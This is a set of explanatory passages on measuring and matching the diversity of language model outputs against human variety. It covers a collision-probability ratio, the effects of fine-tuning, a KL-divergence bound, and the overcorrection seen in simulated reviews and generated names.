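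Fine-tuning on a small training set could make the text less varied. One Qwen model started close to the human level, but fine-tuning on a little data raised its R to 2.22 on one survey. Training on more data lowered it again.

In a second test, the models wrote computer programs, and the researchers measured how similar the programs' structures were. Two models wrote less varied programs than human programmers did, and two wrote more varied ones, with R between 0.74 and 1.64. Fine-tuning on human programs moved R closer to 1 for all four. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't always reduce variety. It did in the OLMo models, which were trained on example answers largely from other models, while Skobelev and colleagues used answers from the people they wanted to match.

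They also prove that the two collision probabilities can't be far apart if the model is close enough to the human distribution:

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human distribution and the model's. The guarantee is loose. If the divergence is 0.01 and the human collision probability is 0.10, the model's collision probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20.

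No one has yet shown that this works for reviews. A survey question has a handful of possible answers, but two reviews are almost never identical, so R would need a measure of similarity, as it did for the programs. That would bring back all the problems of embeddings and word counts. Even a matching R would not show that a model chooses words as people do. People write "gripping" more often than "talky", but a model that swapped the two frequencies would still have an R of exactly 1.

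Aiming for the variety of human writing would still prevent some overcorrection. Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge that their strictest method reuses names less than human novelists do, and they recommend a milder setting for natural results. Lanchantin and colleagues' model invented 10,000 people with about 5,200 different first names, probably far more than 10,000 real people from one country would have. Nair and colleagues' tuned prompts also made simulated film reviewers less predictable than real ones.

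If the goal is to match human writing, a model should use a stock phrase about as often as people do. If 20% of human reviewers call a certain thriller gripping, about 20% of simulated reviews should too. The rest should contain the kinds of remark that people make instead, such as a complaint about the ending or a comparison with the book. Banning words or raising entropy doesn't supply these remarks.
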